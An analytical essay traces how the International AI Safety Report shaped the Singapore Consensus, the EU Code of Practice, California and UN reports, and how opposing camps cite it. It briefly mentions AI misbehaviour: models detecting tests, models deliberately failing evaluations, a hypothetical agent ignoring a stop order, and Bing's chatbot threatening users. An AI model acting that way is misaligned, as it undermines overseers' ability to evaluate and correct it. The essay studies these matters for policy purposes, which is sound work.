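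Most of this is ordinary good practice in measurement, and the network doesn't credit it to the report. The list also leaves out the problem of models that recognise tests, which Bengio and colleagues made prominent two months later. The network would probably have included it if it had been working from drafts of the report. Members later met in Seoul and produced a best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. A change in such a document soon after a new edition of the report would be better evidence of instrumental use than the network's name.

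### The Singapore Consensus

The report's influence is much easier to see in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Eight scientists, including Bengio, wrote a draft for a conference on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors included staff of the British, French, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes and of the EU AI Office, all acting as individuals.

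Song and colleagues took their definition of general-purpose AI from the January 2025 edition. They say the report inspired their structure, which divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also match parts of that structure to chapters of the report.

They twice use the report to justify particular research. First, they cite the evidence dilemma and argue for methods that can assess a risk before it has caused harm, such as scenario analysis and the probability estimates used in the nuclear industry. They also quote the report's finding that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and conclude from it that researchers need better ways to assess that risk, for example by estimating how often a proposed method of control would succeed.

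This reaches the second step of the four-step scale, and readers can use the citations to trace the arguments to the report. But the priorities don't oblige anyone to fund or do the research. Song and colleagues also drew on 13 other sources, including the British institute's Challenge Fund priorities and lists from AI companies, so most of the topics would probably have appeared without the report.

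It is also unclear whether the institutes changed their plans afterwards. The British agenda was public within about ten days of the conference, too soon for the conference to have shaped much of it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list of research priorities after a second meeting in May 2026. It describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. It proposes what researchers should study next, while the Report reviews what they already know. California's working group similarly went beyond assessment when it turned the evidence dilemma into advice about disclosure.

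The new list gives more attention to tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and to models that anyone can download and modify. It also makes societal resilience a fourth main area of research. The 2026 edition had covered all three subjects a few months earlier. But the stated reason for adding the fourth area is the growing number of incidents, and the British institute was already funding work on resilience before the first Consensus.

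### Circular or ordinary science

The best-documented feedback loop between an institute and the report involves the report itself rather than a test result. The AI Security Institute helped to produce the interim edition and then used it to make the case for its own further work. Describing its early work in 2024, the institute said it had started by launching an international review of the science and was providing the secretariat. It called the interim edition "today's baseline" and presented defining "tomorrow's red lines" as its next task.

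The Singapore Consensus could create a second case of circular citation, in which the British institute justifies its next round of grants by citing a document based partly on its own priorities. The institute's funding priorities went into the 2025 list, and the 2026 list is meant to inform research funding.

A critic could say that a government body is making its own priorities look like the view of the world's scientists. An institute that tests models benefits if an assessment finds that the world needs more and better tests. The institute also keeps some methods secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't check all of its results.

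A defender would answer that science normally works this way. Laboratories publish results, reviews summarise them, and laboratories use the reviews to choose their next experiments. Safety institutes sometimes test models before public release, and an assessment that ignored those results would be worse informed. Reviewers from companies and civil society groups also comment on the report before publication.

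The defender is right about the exchange in general, but readers may count the same evidence twice, as the critic warns. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can help an amateur attack a computer network. An institute's test then produces a result that is three times as likely if the model can help as if it can't, which should raise her estimate to 75%. If she later reads about the same test in an assessment and treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate to 90% without having learned anything new.

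She can avoid the mistake by following the citation back to the original test and checking whether anyone else has repeated it. The network's rule that evaluators should describe their methods would help, at least for tests that aren't secret. Repeated tests of the same model by institutes outside the secretariat, such as those in Singapore and South Korea, would also help.

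## Words and categories that spread from the assessments

Conceptual use of an assessment leaves few traces in rules or tests, so it is easiest to find in vocabulary. The phrase "evidence dilemma" spread from the International AI Safety Report to other documents, including the UN Scientific Panel's first report. Most other terms that readers might credit to the Safety Report are older, and part of one definition in it seems to come from EU law.

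### How to trace a term

To trace a term, a researcher looks for its first use, checks how the assessment defines it, and searches for it in later policy texts. Whether the term can be attributed to the assessment usually depends on whether later writers could have got it from somewhere else. "Bias" appears in the 2025 edition and in many AI policies, but people were complaining about biased algorithms long before 2025. An unusual phrase is better evidence, especially if later writers cite the assessment for it or repeat its definition.

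Officials may pick up a fashionable term without changing how they think, so counting how often a phrase appears can overstate conceptual use.

### The evidence dilemma

The idea is much older than the phrase. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, pointed out that a society can easily change a new technology while its harms are still unknown, but that by the time they are clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

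The phrase appeared among the key findings of the January 2025 edition. Bengio's example was students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. When a risk can grow that fast, preparing for it is better than reacting to it, but officials who prepare can't be sure it will ever appear. He also described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance on safeguards that new evidence would trigger, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

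By July 2025, California's working group, a California legislative committee and the scientists behind the Singapore Consensus had all used the phrase "evidence dilemma" and credited the Safety Report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still presented the phrase as their own, writing of "what this Report calls the 'evidence dilemma'". The UN Scientific Panel adopted it that July, and its report cites the 2026 edition when it introduces the dilemma in the chapter on governance. The citation leaves little doubt about where the Panel got the phrase, but Bengio co-chairs the Panel, so this is weak evidence that the idea persuaded anyone new.

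The wording of the "evidence dilemma" changed as the idea spread. The web page for the UN report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, calls it an "evidence challenge", and Le Poidevin, covering the launch for Reuters, wrote of a "growing dilemma". A search for "evidence dilemma" would miss both.

| Source | Danger of acting early | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|
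| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or unable to reduce the risk at all |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Measures may be ineffective or even harmful, and may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable to serious harm |
| UN Scientific Panel's report, July 2026 | Decisions lack scientific grounding | It may be too late to intervene |
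| UN web page, July 2026 | None given | It may be too late to act |
| Reuters, July 2026 | None given | Evidence struggles to keep pace with AI |

The warning that acting early can do harm became stronger between the two editions of the Safety Report, but it shrank or disappeared in the UN versions, leaving something close to Collingridge's point. The UN web page covers the danger of waiting but not the harm a hasty rule could do.

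The Panel also uses "evidence dilemma" in a second sense. After listing problems with testing AI, such as models that have memorised the answers, its members conclude that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". Here the term seems to mean the difficulty of measuring AI rather than the choice of when to act. Better tests would ease that difficulty, but a government would still have to decide what to do until it had them.

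### General-purpose AI

The term "general-purpose AI" mostly spread from policy into the assessment. By December 2022, EU governments were using "general purpose AI system" in their negotiating position on the AI Act. A year later, governments at Bletchley defined "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could perform "a wide variety of tasks". The interim edition of May 2024 has nearly the same definition of general-purpose AI, which Bengio described as "AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks".

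The January 2025 edition is even closer to the EU's wording. In the preamble to the AI Act, legislators wrote that large generative models allow for flexible generation of content "that can readily accommodate a wide range of distinctive tasks". The edition describes such models in almost the same words, with "output" in place of "content" and "distinct" in place of "distinctive". The Act had been public for about six months by then, and the two texts are unlikely to have been worded independently.

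The United Nations report may have taken its definition of general-purpose AI from the assessment. The assessment's January 2025 edition defines a general-purpose model as one that "can perform, or can be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks". The United Nations report defines foundation models and general-purpose AI by "their ability to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks". But a national law that uses the term "general-purpose AI" is poor evidence that its drafters read either assessment, since they could have taken the term from the AI Act.

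### Loss of control and the three groups of risks

Officials were also using the term "loss of control" before the first assessment. It was a section heading in the discussion paper that the UK published a week before the Bletchley summit. The summit's declaration warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU legislators put the same words into the preamble of the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, two months before the interim edition of the Safety Report came out. So at least one phrase about control entered law from a summit declaration rather than from the report.

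All three editions of the Safety Report sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Malfunctions are unintended harms, such as false medical advice. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any one model, and include job losses.

This division has clear predecessors. In 2019 the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that the usual split between accidents and misuse left out structural risks, which arise from how AI changes the world around it. The UK's discussion paper grouped risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, after a section on "cross-cutting risk factors". The interim edition also has a section with that title. The British government ran the secretariat, so its paper is the most likely model for the grouping. The Safety Report's one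 real change was to put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside bias and unreliable answers.

There is little sign that policymakers adopted the three groups. The EU's Code of Practice lists its risks one by one, and the UN Scientific Panel arranges its findings by subject, such as the economy or human rights.

### The evaluation gap

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for cases where a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world.

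Within months, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI blog, took up the term. It credits the Safety Report with the finding that tests often fail to predict performance, but uses the term more broadly, for a general shortage of good evaluation. It recommends testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners and agreeing on standards across borders. A descriptive finding thus became the basis for recommendations, much as the evidence dilemma became an argument for disclosure in California.

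The post carries a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' opinions, so it doesn't show that the OECD or any government has adopted the term. The policies it describes also don't depend on the 2026 edition. For example, the White House called for an "evaluation ecosystem" in its AI Action Plan seven months before that edition appeared. "Evaluation gap" also isn't distinctive enough to trace without a citation. Development aid researchers were using it in 2006 for the lack of good studies of whether aid programmes work.

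### Agreeing on a word and disagreeing about its meaning

With a shared term, negotiators don't have to argue about each product. If they agree that a text covers general-purpose AI, they have settled that it applies to the model behind ChatGPT and not to software that only screens job applications.

The danger is that they agree on a word and mean different things by it. "Systemic risk" is the worst case.

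| Text | What "systemic risk" refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models | Help with cyberattacks |
| International AI Safety Report | Harm from the widespread use of general-purpose AI | Job losses |
| UN Scientific Panel's report | No single meaning | Chatbots that flatter their users; collusion between AI agents |

The Safety Report classes help with cyberattacks as malicious use, whereas the EU's definition treats it as a systemic risk. The report does count job losses as a systemic risk, but the Code doesn't require companies to assess them. The Safety Report notes in a footnote that its usage differs from EU law. Delegates who haven't seen the footnote could sign a promise to "address systemic risks" with some thinking of unemployment and others of cyberattacks.

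The meaning of "loss of control" also varies between documents, though less obviously. In the Safety Report it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 edition concludes that AI systems can't yet cause this. In the EU Code it covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The UN Scientific Panel writes about losing control of "one or more AI agents", and warns that the risk grows as people give agents more freedom to act.

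If an AI agent ignored an order to stop and kept working for an hour until engineers cut off its access, the incident could count as loss of control under the Code's definition, and probably in the Panel's sense. It wouldn't count under the Safety Report's definition, because the engineers had a way to regain control. Two officials who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

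### Which harms get a heading

Critics of the focus on advanced AI object that its categories give some harms more attention than others. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained to the prime minister that the summit was concentrating on remote risks from "frontier" AI and marginalising the workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

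The Safety Report's focus on general-purpose AI supports part of their case because it leaves out systems built for a single task. Bengio acknowledges that these systems can cause harm through biased hiring decisions, car crashes and bad medical recommendations. The facial recognition system behind Robert Williams's wrongful arrest would also fall outside the report's scope.

Critics can also count the sections that each edition gives to particular risks. The 2024 and 2025 editions each had 13, and the 2026 edition has eight. All four sections on malicious use remain in some form. Only one of the six sections on systemic risks remains, the one on jobs, alongside a new section on human autonomy. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research no longer have their own headings.

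The cuts came from the decision to cover only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, not from the three groups, which had room for all 13 sections. Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose those risks because the evidence dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". By that standard, the better the evidence for a harm, the less reason there was to give it a section. The 2025 edition listed biased outputs among the harms that were "already well established", and a year later they had no section of their own. The writers didn't apply the standard strictly, though, since scams and sexual images made without consent were equally well established and kept their sections.

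The dilemma can also draw attention away from another reason evidence is missing, which is that companies don't share some of what they have. A minister who thinks AI simply moves too fast for science may fund more research rather than demand evidence from companies. Both assessments do describe this imbalance between companies and governments, however, and California's working group quoted the dilemma and still recommended disclosure.

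The Safety Report has a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism. It says that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN Scientific Panel, cover the wider effects of AI. The earlier editions didn't neglect those effects. In the January 2025 edition, the section on the environment is about 11 pages long, slightly longer than the one on loss of control.

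The UN Scientific Panel's report supports the claim that others are covering the risks that the 2026 Safety Report leaves out. The titles of its seven subject areas include human rights and child safety, while loss of control appears as one item in a discussion of AI agents. But this division of labour works only if governments read both reports. Officials who use the Safety Report as their checklist of AI risks will find no heading for bias or privacy, and may wrongly infer that the report omits them because they are less important.

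## How opposing camps cite the same assessment

Supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules have both cited the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Some supporters cite the uncertainty in the evidence as a reason to act, although we might expect them to cite the possible harms and opponents to cite the uncertainty. The two camps mostly agree on what the edition says about the evidence but disagree about who should have to prove what before a government acts.

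### Uncertainty as a reason to wait or to act

The AI Frontiers op-ed *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. To support its view that the case for restriction is speculative, it cites two findings from the January 2025 edition: experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and there is "no scientific consensus" on the risk of AI manipulating public opinion.

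The op-ed cites the edition accurately but selectively. In the edition, some experts think loss of control is implausible, others think it likely, and a third group thinks the odds are modest but the harm would be so severe that the risk deserves attention anyway. The op-ed mentions only that experts disagree, leaving out the third group's reason for caution. It also leaves out a point in its own favour, that experts broadly agreed the AI systems of the time couldn't cause such a loss. On manipulation, the edition reports limited evidence about how common and effective such efforts are, but it also says AI makes persuasive content easier to produce in bulk.

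The Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, used the same edition to argue for more regulation. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government, proposed relying on existing laws and adding technology-specific rules only "as a last resort", according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. The Commission also wanted the government to pause its work on mandatory guardrails. The Gradient Institute replied a month later in *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), a summary of its submission. It accepts that the Commission's approach can work for traditional technologies, including some AI, but draws on the January 2025 edition to argue that advanced AI is exceptional, partly because nobody knows how its capabilities will develop.

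This citation is also fair, because the institute presents the conclusion as its own. However, the edition includes slow progress among its possible futures, and existing laws might keep up in that case.

The op-ed and the submission concern different policies, and neither was a reply to the other. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) conflicts more directly with the op-ed. It proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can reduce its risks effectively. If experts still disagree about a model's risks when its developer wants to release it, the government lacks the evidence to stop the release under the op-ed's rule, while the developer lacks the evidence to go ahead under the rule in *Beyond the Binary*, so a minister can't choose between the rules based on the finding that experts disagree.

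The disagreement can persist even if both sides accept the same numbers. The AI Frontiers op-ed treats risk as the product of probability, consequence and confidence in the estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the experts see no chance that releasing a model will cause a disaster and half see a 4% chance. The disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and the release would bring 15 units of benefit.

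- An official who averages the experts gets a 2% chance and an expected cost of 20, so she restricts the model.
- An official who then halves the cost because the estimates are shaky gets 10, so he permits it.
- An official who plans for the pessimists being right gets 40, so she restricts it.

The average already includes the optimists' estimates, so halving it needs further justification, such as evidence that speculative estimates usually run too high. Planning around the pessimists' estimates also needs further justification.

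### Which citations fit the expected pattern

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call for governments to require much more information from AI companies. They quote the interim edition on how difficult it is to assess AI's effects on society, rather than its list of harms, and argue that policymakers who rely on existing evidence will neglect whatever is hard to measure.

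The civil society letter about the EU's Code of Practice is a better example of this pattern, because its signatories cited harms that the January 2025 edition described as well established.

| Text | Position | What it takes from the assessment | What the assessment also says | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers op-ed | Permit open models by default | Experts disagree about loss of control; no consensus on manipulation | Some experts want attention to loss of control even at modest odds | Accurate but selective |
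| Gradient Institute submission | Go beyond conventional regulation | Capabilities will develop in uncertain ways | Progress could be slow | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | Require companies to produce evidence | Effects on society are hard to assess | It endorses no policy | Yes |
| Civil society letter on the EU Code | Keep discrimination on the required list | Several harms are well established | It recommends no methods, though the letter says it does | Partly |

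Opponents of regulation could also point out that the assessment recommends no rules, but it doesn't advise against them either.

The 2026 edition gives both camps new material, sometimes in the same sentence. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), Bengio and his co-authors write that progress could "plateau near current capability levels" or "accelerate dramatically". Quoting only one of these possibilities would mislead readers. They also write, "It has been argued that developers' incentives are not well-aligned" with thorough risk assessment. An advocate who left out "It has been argued that" would present a reported opinion as a finding.

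Texts that cite the assessment to argue for regulatory restraint seem harder to find than texts that cite it to argue for rules. One possible reason is that people who place the burden of proof on regulators can wait for the other side to produce evidence and then call it insufficient, without citing anything themselves.

### Why more science may not end the dispute

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) gives an earlier example of two camps citing the same report. Oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean. Biologists and environmentalists feared that the noise would hurt whales. The US National Research Council studied the question but could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers read its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists read it as support for their objections.

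Sarewitz attributes such disputes to an "excess of objectivity". Research on a complex problem produces so many sound facts that people with different values can each assemble a respectable case. Nobody can combine all the facts, so everyone has to choose among them, and citing them selectively is not necessarily dishonest.

He also thinks a scientist's field can shape which facts seem important. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from modified corn had spread into native Mexican varieties. Their harshest critics, who worked on engineering individual plants, attacked the laboratory methods. An ecologist who studied how genes spread in the wild accepted some of the criticism but still thought part of the work was important. In AI, people who build open models may likewise think first of the uses they intend, while security researchers think of the uses nobody planned. An assessment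 written by about 100 experts from many fields will probably contain findings that each group considers important.

Sarewitz doesn't expect better measurement to settle conflicts over values. He compares them with the US presidential election of 2000, which was decided by a few hundred votes in Florida. An unofficial recount later showed that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. The courts settled the election in 36 days without establishing the true total, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the process. Sarewitz concludes that politicians should argue openly about values before they turn to science for help. For open models, this would mean deciding who has to prove what before turning to the assessment for evidence.

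In his environmental cases the dispute persisted, so they can't show how often new evidence ends one. Evidence could also narrow the dispute over AI if both sides said in advance what evidence would change their positions. The op-ed's rule, for example, includes a threshold of confidence. If its supporters said what evidence would meet that threshold, a later edition of the assessment could show whether anyone had found it.

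### Borrowed authority

In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Boswell asks why governments keep commissioning research and then adopt policies that ignore it. Electoral pressure or a lack of time could explain why they ignore the research, but not why they keep paying for more. She argues that research also has two symbolic functions. Its legitimizing function is to make an organisation look well informed, which can help the organisation claim money or control over a policy area. Its substantiating function is to lend authority to a particular position, especially on a highly contested issue.

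The distinction is useful for AI because people refer to an assessment differently for each function. A government that wants to look well informed can praise the assessment without mentioning anything in it, as the leaders at Seoul did, but a campaigner who wants to win an argument needs a passage that supports her side. The op-ed and the Gradient Institute's submission both rely on particular findings, so they fit the substantiating function.

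Boswell rejects the simpler theory that people settle their interests first and then pick whatever research suits them. That theory doesn't explain why they choose one piece of research over another, or why citing it would impress anyone. Citing research gives a position authority only where people value expert knowledge. Both AI camps presumably cite the assessment because they expect their readers to respect it.

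### How American parties use science

The best data on rival camps' use of research come from the United States. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang used the policy database Overton to examine 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

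When control of a congressional committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained on average 196 more citations to science over the next two-year term, so differences between committees don't explain the gap between the parties in Congress.

The parties also cited different papers. Of the papers cited at least twice in congressional documents, 31.1% were cited by both parties, compared with the 58.7% expected if party made no difference. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%. The gap remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one such pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning think tank cited several papers on who gains and loses, while the right-leaning one cited almost only research on jobs. The two documents cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common.

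An assessment could hide a split like this. If one report had summarised all 62 papers, both think tanks could have cited it, one for its chapter on incomes and the other for its chapter on jobs. A database would then record a shared source, although the two sides relied on different evidence. Both AI camps could therefore cite the same assessment without accepting the same facts.

Citations of the same assessment by opposing camps aren't very surprising. In Congress, papers with at least 14 citations were cited by both parties about as often as chance would predict. A prominent assessment would probably attract citations from both sides even if each side strongly preferred its own sources.

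Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government. Among Democrats, 96% at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. If the same holds for AI, Democrats will give an assessment's scientific credentials much more weight than Republicans will. But the researchers acknowledge that scientists, who lean Democratic, may do more work on questions that interest Democrats, which would give that party more to cite.

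The data end in 2021 and cover political parties, which are a poor match for the camps in the AI debate. For example, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, had urged him to veto it because she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

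Lofgren was one of several people calling at the time for AI policy to rest on firmer evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems.

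Casper and colleagues answer that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies know the most about their models and publish what suits them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. A good safety record is also weak evidence about accidents that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth. Industries that face regulation have often demanded more proof to delay it. Casper and colleagues set a 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco beside the 2024 letter that Lofgren signed, hide the subjects, and invite readers to guess which is which.

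The quiz is good rhetoric but weaker as an argument. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, so it was unreasonable to demand more. A similarly worded demand for more evidence about AI would be reasonable if the existing evidence were thin. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's reasoning, but they don't refute it.

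Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, Britain and Canada had each adopted only one of these as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

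Opponents reply that weak evidence produces bad rules. In a statement to the US Senate, Casado warned that unsupported predictions of doom could lead to misguided regulation, which would hold back useful AI and distract from immediate problems such as cyberattacks. Process rules can also be more burdensome than their supporters suggest. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", and note that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. But their proposed rules also include outside assessments of models, and legislators in New York and California dropped compulsory audits from their bills, which suggests either that audits are a real burden or that companies fear what auditors would find.

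The two camps of researchers agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's high standard of evidence applies to highly committal policies, and he later helped write the California report that recommended disclosure and incident reporting. Casper and Bommasani also both helped write the January 2025 edition, so they could agree on an account of the evidence while disagreeing in public about how much evidence a law needs. Bommasani considers that edition the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but thinks the field still lacks a process for reaching scientific consensus. Such a process might settle some factual disputes, but deciding how much evidence a law needs is a political choice.

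### Whether strategic citation is influence

Strategic citation is a symbolic use of the assessment, and it matters only if it changes the argument or how readers receive it. The op-ed's writers could have cited a survey of AI researchers to show that experts disagree, and the Gradient Institute could have cited the studies behind the January 2025 edition. The institute's submission also does not seem to have changed the Productivity Commission's general approach. Dawson and Amir (2026) report in *Harnessing data and digital technology* that the Commission's final version, released three months later, still urged care over any AI-specific regulation and supported only measures that a review of existing law had shown to be necessary.

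A shared text more plausibly influences the debate as a whole. When both sides treat one document as an authority, each can check the other's claims against it, which is harder when they cite different papers. Shared sources are rare. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* reports that only 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers were cited in both Republican and Democratic documents. The study behind that figure, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that these papers had unusually large influence. This may be because both parties tend to cite important papers, though, rather than because shared citation makes a paper important.

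A concession from either camp would be better evidence of an assessment's influence than any number of quotations supporting that camp's position, just as it is better evidence when a government adopts a policy it had resisted. For example, a campaigner for open models might accept a restriction she had opposed after a new edition reported strong evidence that AI-written propaganda changes votes.

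## Experts who wrote both the assessments and the policies

Three of the nine people who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter had also worked on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, now also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. People who work on both an assessment and a policy can carry ideas from one to the other without a citation. This influence is plausible but hard to study, because the same experts might have written the same rules even if nobody had commissioned an assessment.

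### Epistemic communities

In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described how groups of experts, which he called epistemic communities, can shape policy. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to them when an issue is too technical or uncertain for officials to know where their interests lie. The experts explain what is at stake and which policies might work, and their influence lasts longer if some of them take official posts.

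Haas expected members of these communities to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby group would carry on.

Three things would count against this explanation in a particular case. The experts may disagree about causes, which leaves them no common message for a government to adopt. The government may have decided what it wanted and then recruited experts who agreed, in which case the policy explains why those experts were involved. And if governments with no access to the experts adopt the same rules, the rules probably have another source.

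Governments are plainly uncertain about AI, which fits Haas's account, but the report's contributors fit it less well. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and his colleagues say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and two of the writers, Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, argued in public about how much evidence a law needs. A smaller group within the 96 experts might share enough beliefs to fit the account. But the safety frameworks central to the Code and several American state laws were already in the companies' Seoul commitments.

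### Matching the rosters

The final safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists nine chairs and vice-chairs from three working groups on its title page. The table compares them with the 96 experts who worked on the January 2025 edition. Some of the details about the British safety institute come from *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk management.

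| Leader of the Code's safety chapter | Working group | Part in the January 2025 edition | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 3 (chair) | Chair | Co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel; reviewed the draft California report |
| Daniel Privitera | 3 | Lead writer | Adviser on the 2026 edition |
| Marietje Schaake | 4 (chair) | Senior adviser | Senior adviser on the 2026 edition |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | 3 | Thanked for support or comments | Co-founded the British safety institute |
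| Alexander Zacherl | 2 | None | Was at the British institute early on |
| Markus Anderljung | 4 | None | Reviewed the draft California report; informal reviewer of the 2026 edition |
| Anka Reuel | 4 | None | Helped to write the California report |
| Matthias Samwald | 2 (chair) | None | None |
| Marta Ziosi | 2 | None | None |

Three of the nine had a formal role in the report, and all three had already worked on the interim edition before the drafting of the Code began. The number rises to five if we include the two who had worked at the institute that hosts the report's secretariat, and to six if we also count Anderljung, who informally reviewed a later edition.

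The other four of the Code's 13 leaders worked on transparency and copyright. They included Bommasani, who helped write all three editions of the report, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee on its advisory panel. In total, five of the 13 leaders had a role in the report.

Similar comparisons are possible for the California working group and the UN Scientific Panel.

| Group | People | Also among the 96 experts of January 2025 | Share |
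|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the Code's safety chapter | 9 | Bengio, Privitera, Schaake | 33% |
| Authors of the California report | 23 | Bommasani, Percy Liang, Deborah Raji, Dawn Song | 17% |
| Reviewers of the draft California report | 24 | Bengio, Arvind Narayanan, Jessica Newman | 13% |
| Members of the UN Scientific Panel | 40 | Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf | 13% |

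The overlap is much smaller as a share of the report's 96 experts, only 11 of whom led the safety chapter, wrote the California report or sit on the UN Scientific Panel. But those 11 include the report's chair and lead writer, who had far more say over the text than an adviser who commented on a draft.

Safety institutes are harder to compare because they are government bodies whose staff change. The rosters show people moving between the institutes and the report. For example, Bengio lists Paul Christiano as a senior adviser on the interim edition who contributed before joining the American institute.

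Officials also link the assessments to the policies. The EU's nominee on the report's advisory panel in January 2025, Juha Heikkilä, worked for the European AI Office, which organised the drafting of the Code. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the secretariat of the UN Scientific Panel. Besides commenting on drafts, government nominees "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the official notice about Bengio's advisory panel.

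Some people also worked on policy first and on the assessment later. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, later joined the writing group of the 2026 edition. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Elena Cryst, who also worked on the California report, reviewed that edition informally. So did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the European Commission lists as chair of the EU's scientific panel on AI. If the 2026 edition and a European or Californian policy contain the same idea, the idea may have come from the policy.

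### What the overlap shows

Before the AI Office had appointed anyone, Zenner and Kutterer (2024) argued in Euronews that the expertise and vision of the chairs and vice-chairs would be crucial to the Code. The rosters show that Bengio and Privitera, who were among those appointed, were also helping to write the January 2025 edition of the report, so they were well placed to use it in the Code. Work on the two texts overlapped. The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, the report's text was finished on 5 December, and the second draft of the Code followed about two weeks later.

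This matters most for the Code's measure on tests that models might deliberately fail, which first appeared in that second draft. The claim that the report influenced this measure passes a hoop test (a check that could have ruled it out) but remains unconfirmed. The drafting of the Code could also have influenced the report. Companies and researchers were sending the drafters comments while the report's writers were still at work, and Bengio or Privitera could have learned something from those comments that improved the report.

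Finding that an expert worked on both the report and a policy is only weak evidence that the report shaped the policy, because governments choose advisers from the same small field anyway. To use invented figures, if the chance of at least one shared expert is 0.9 when the report shaped a policy and 0.8 when it didn't, finding one raises the probability of influence from 0.3 to only 0.33.

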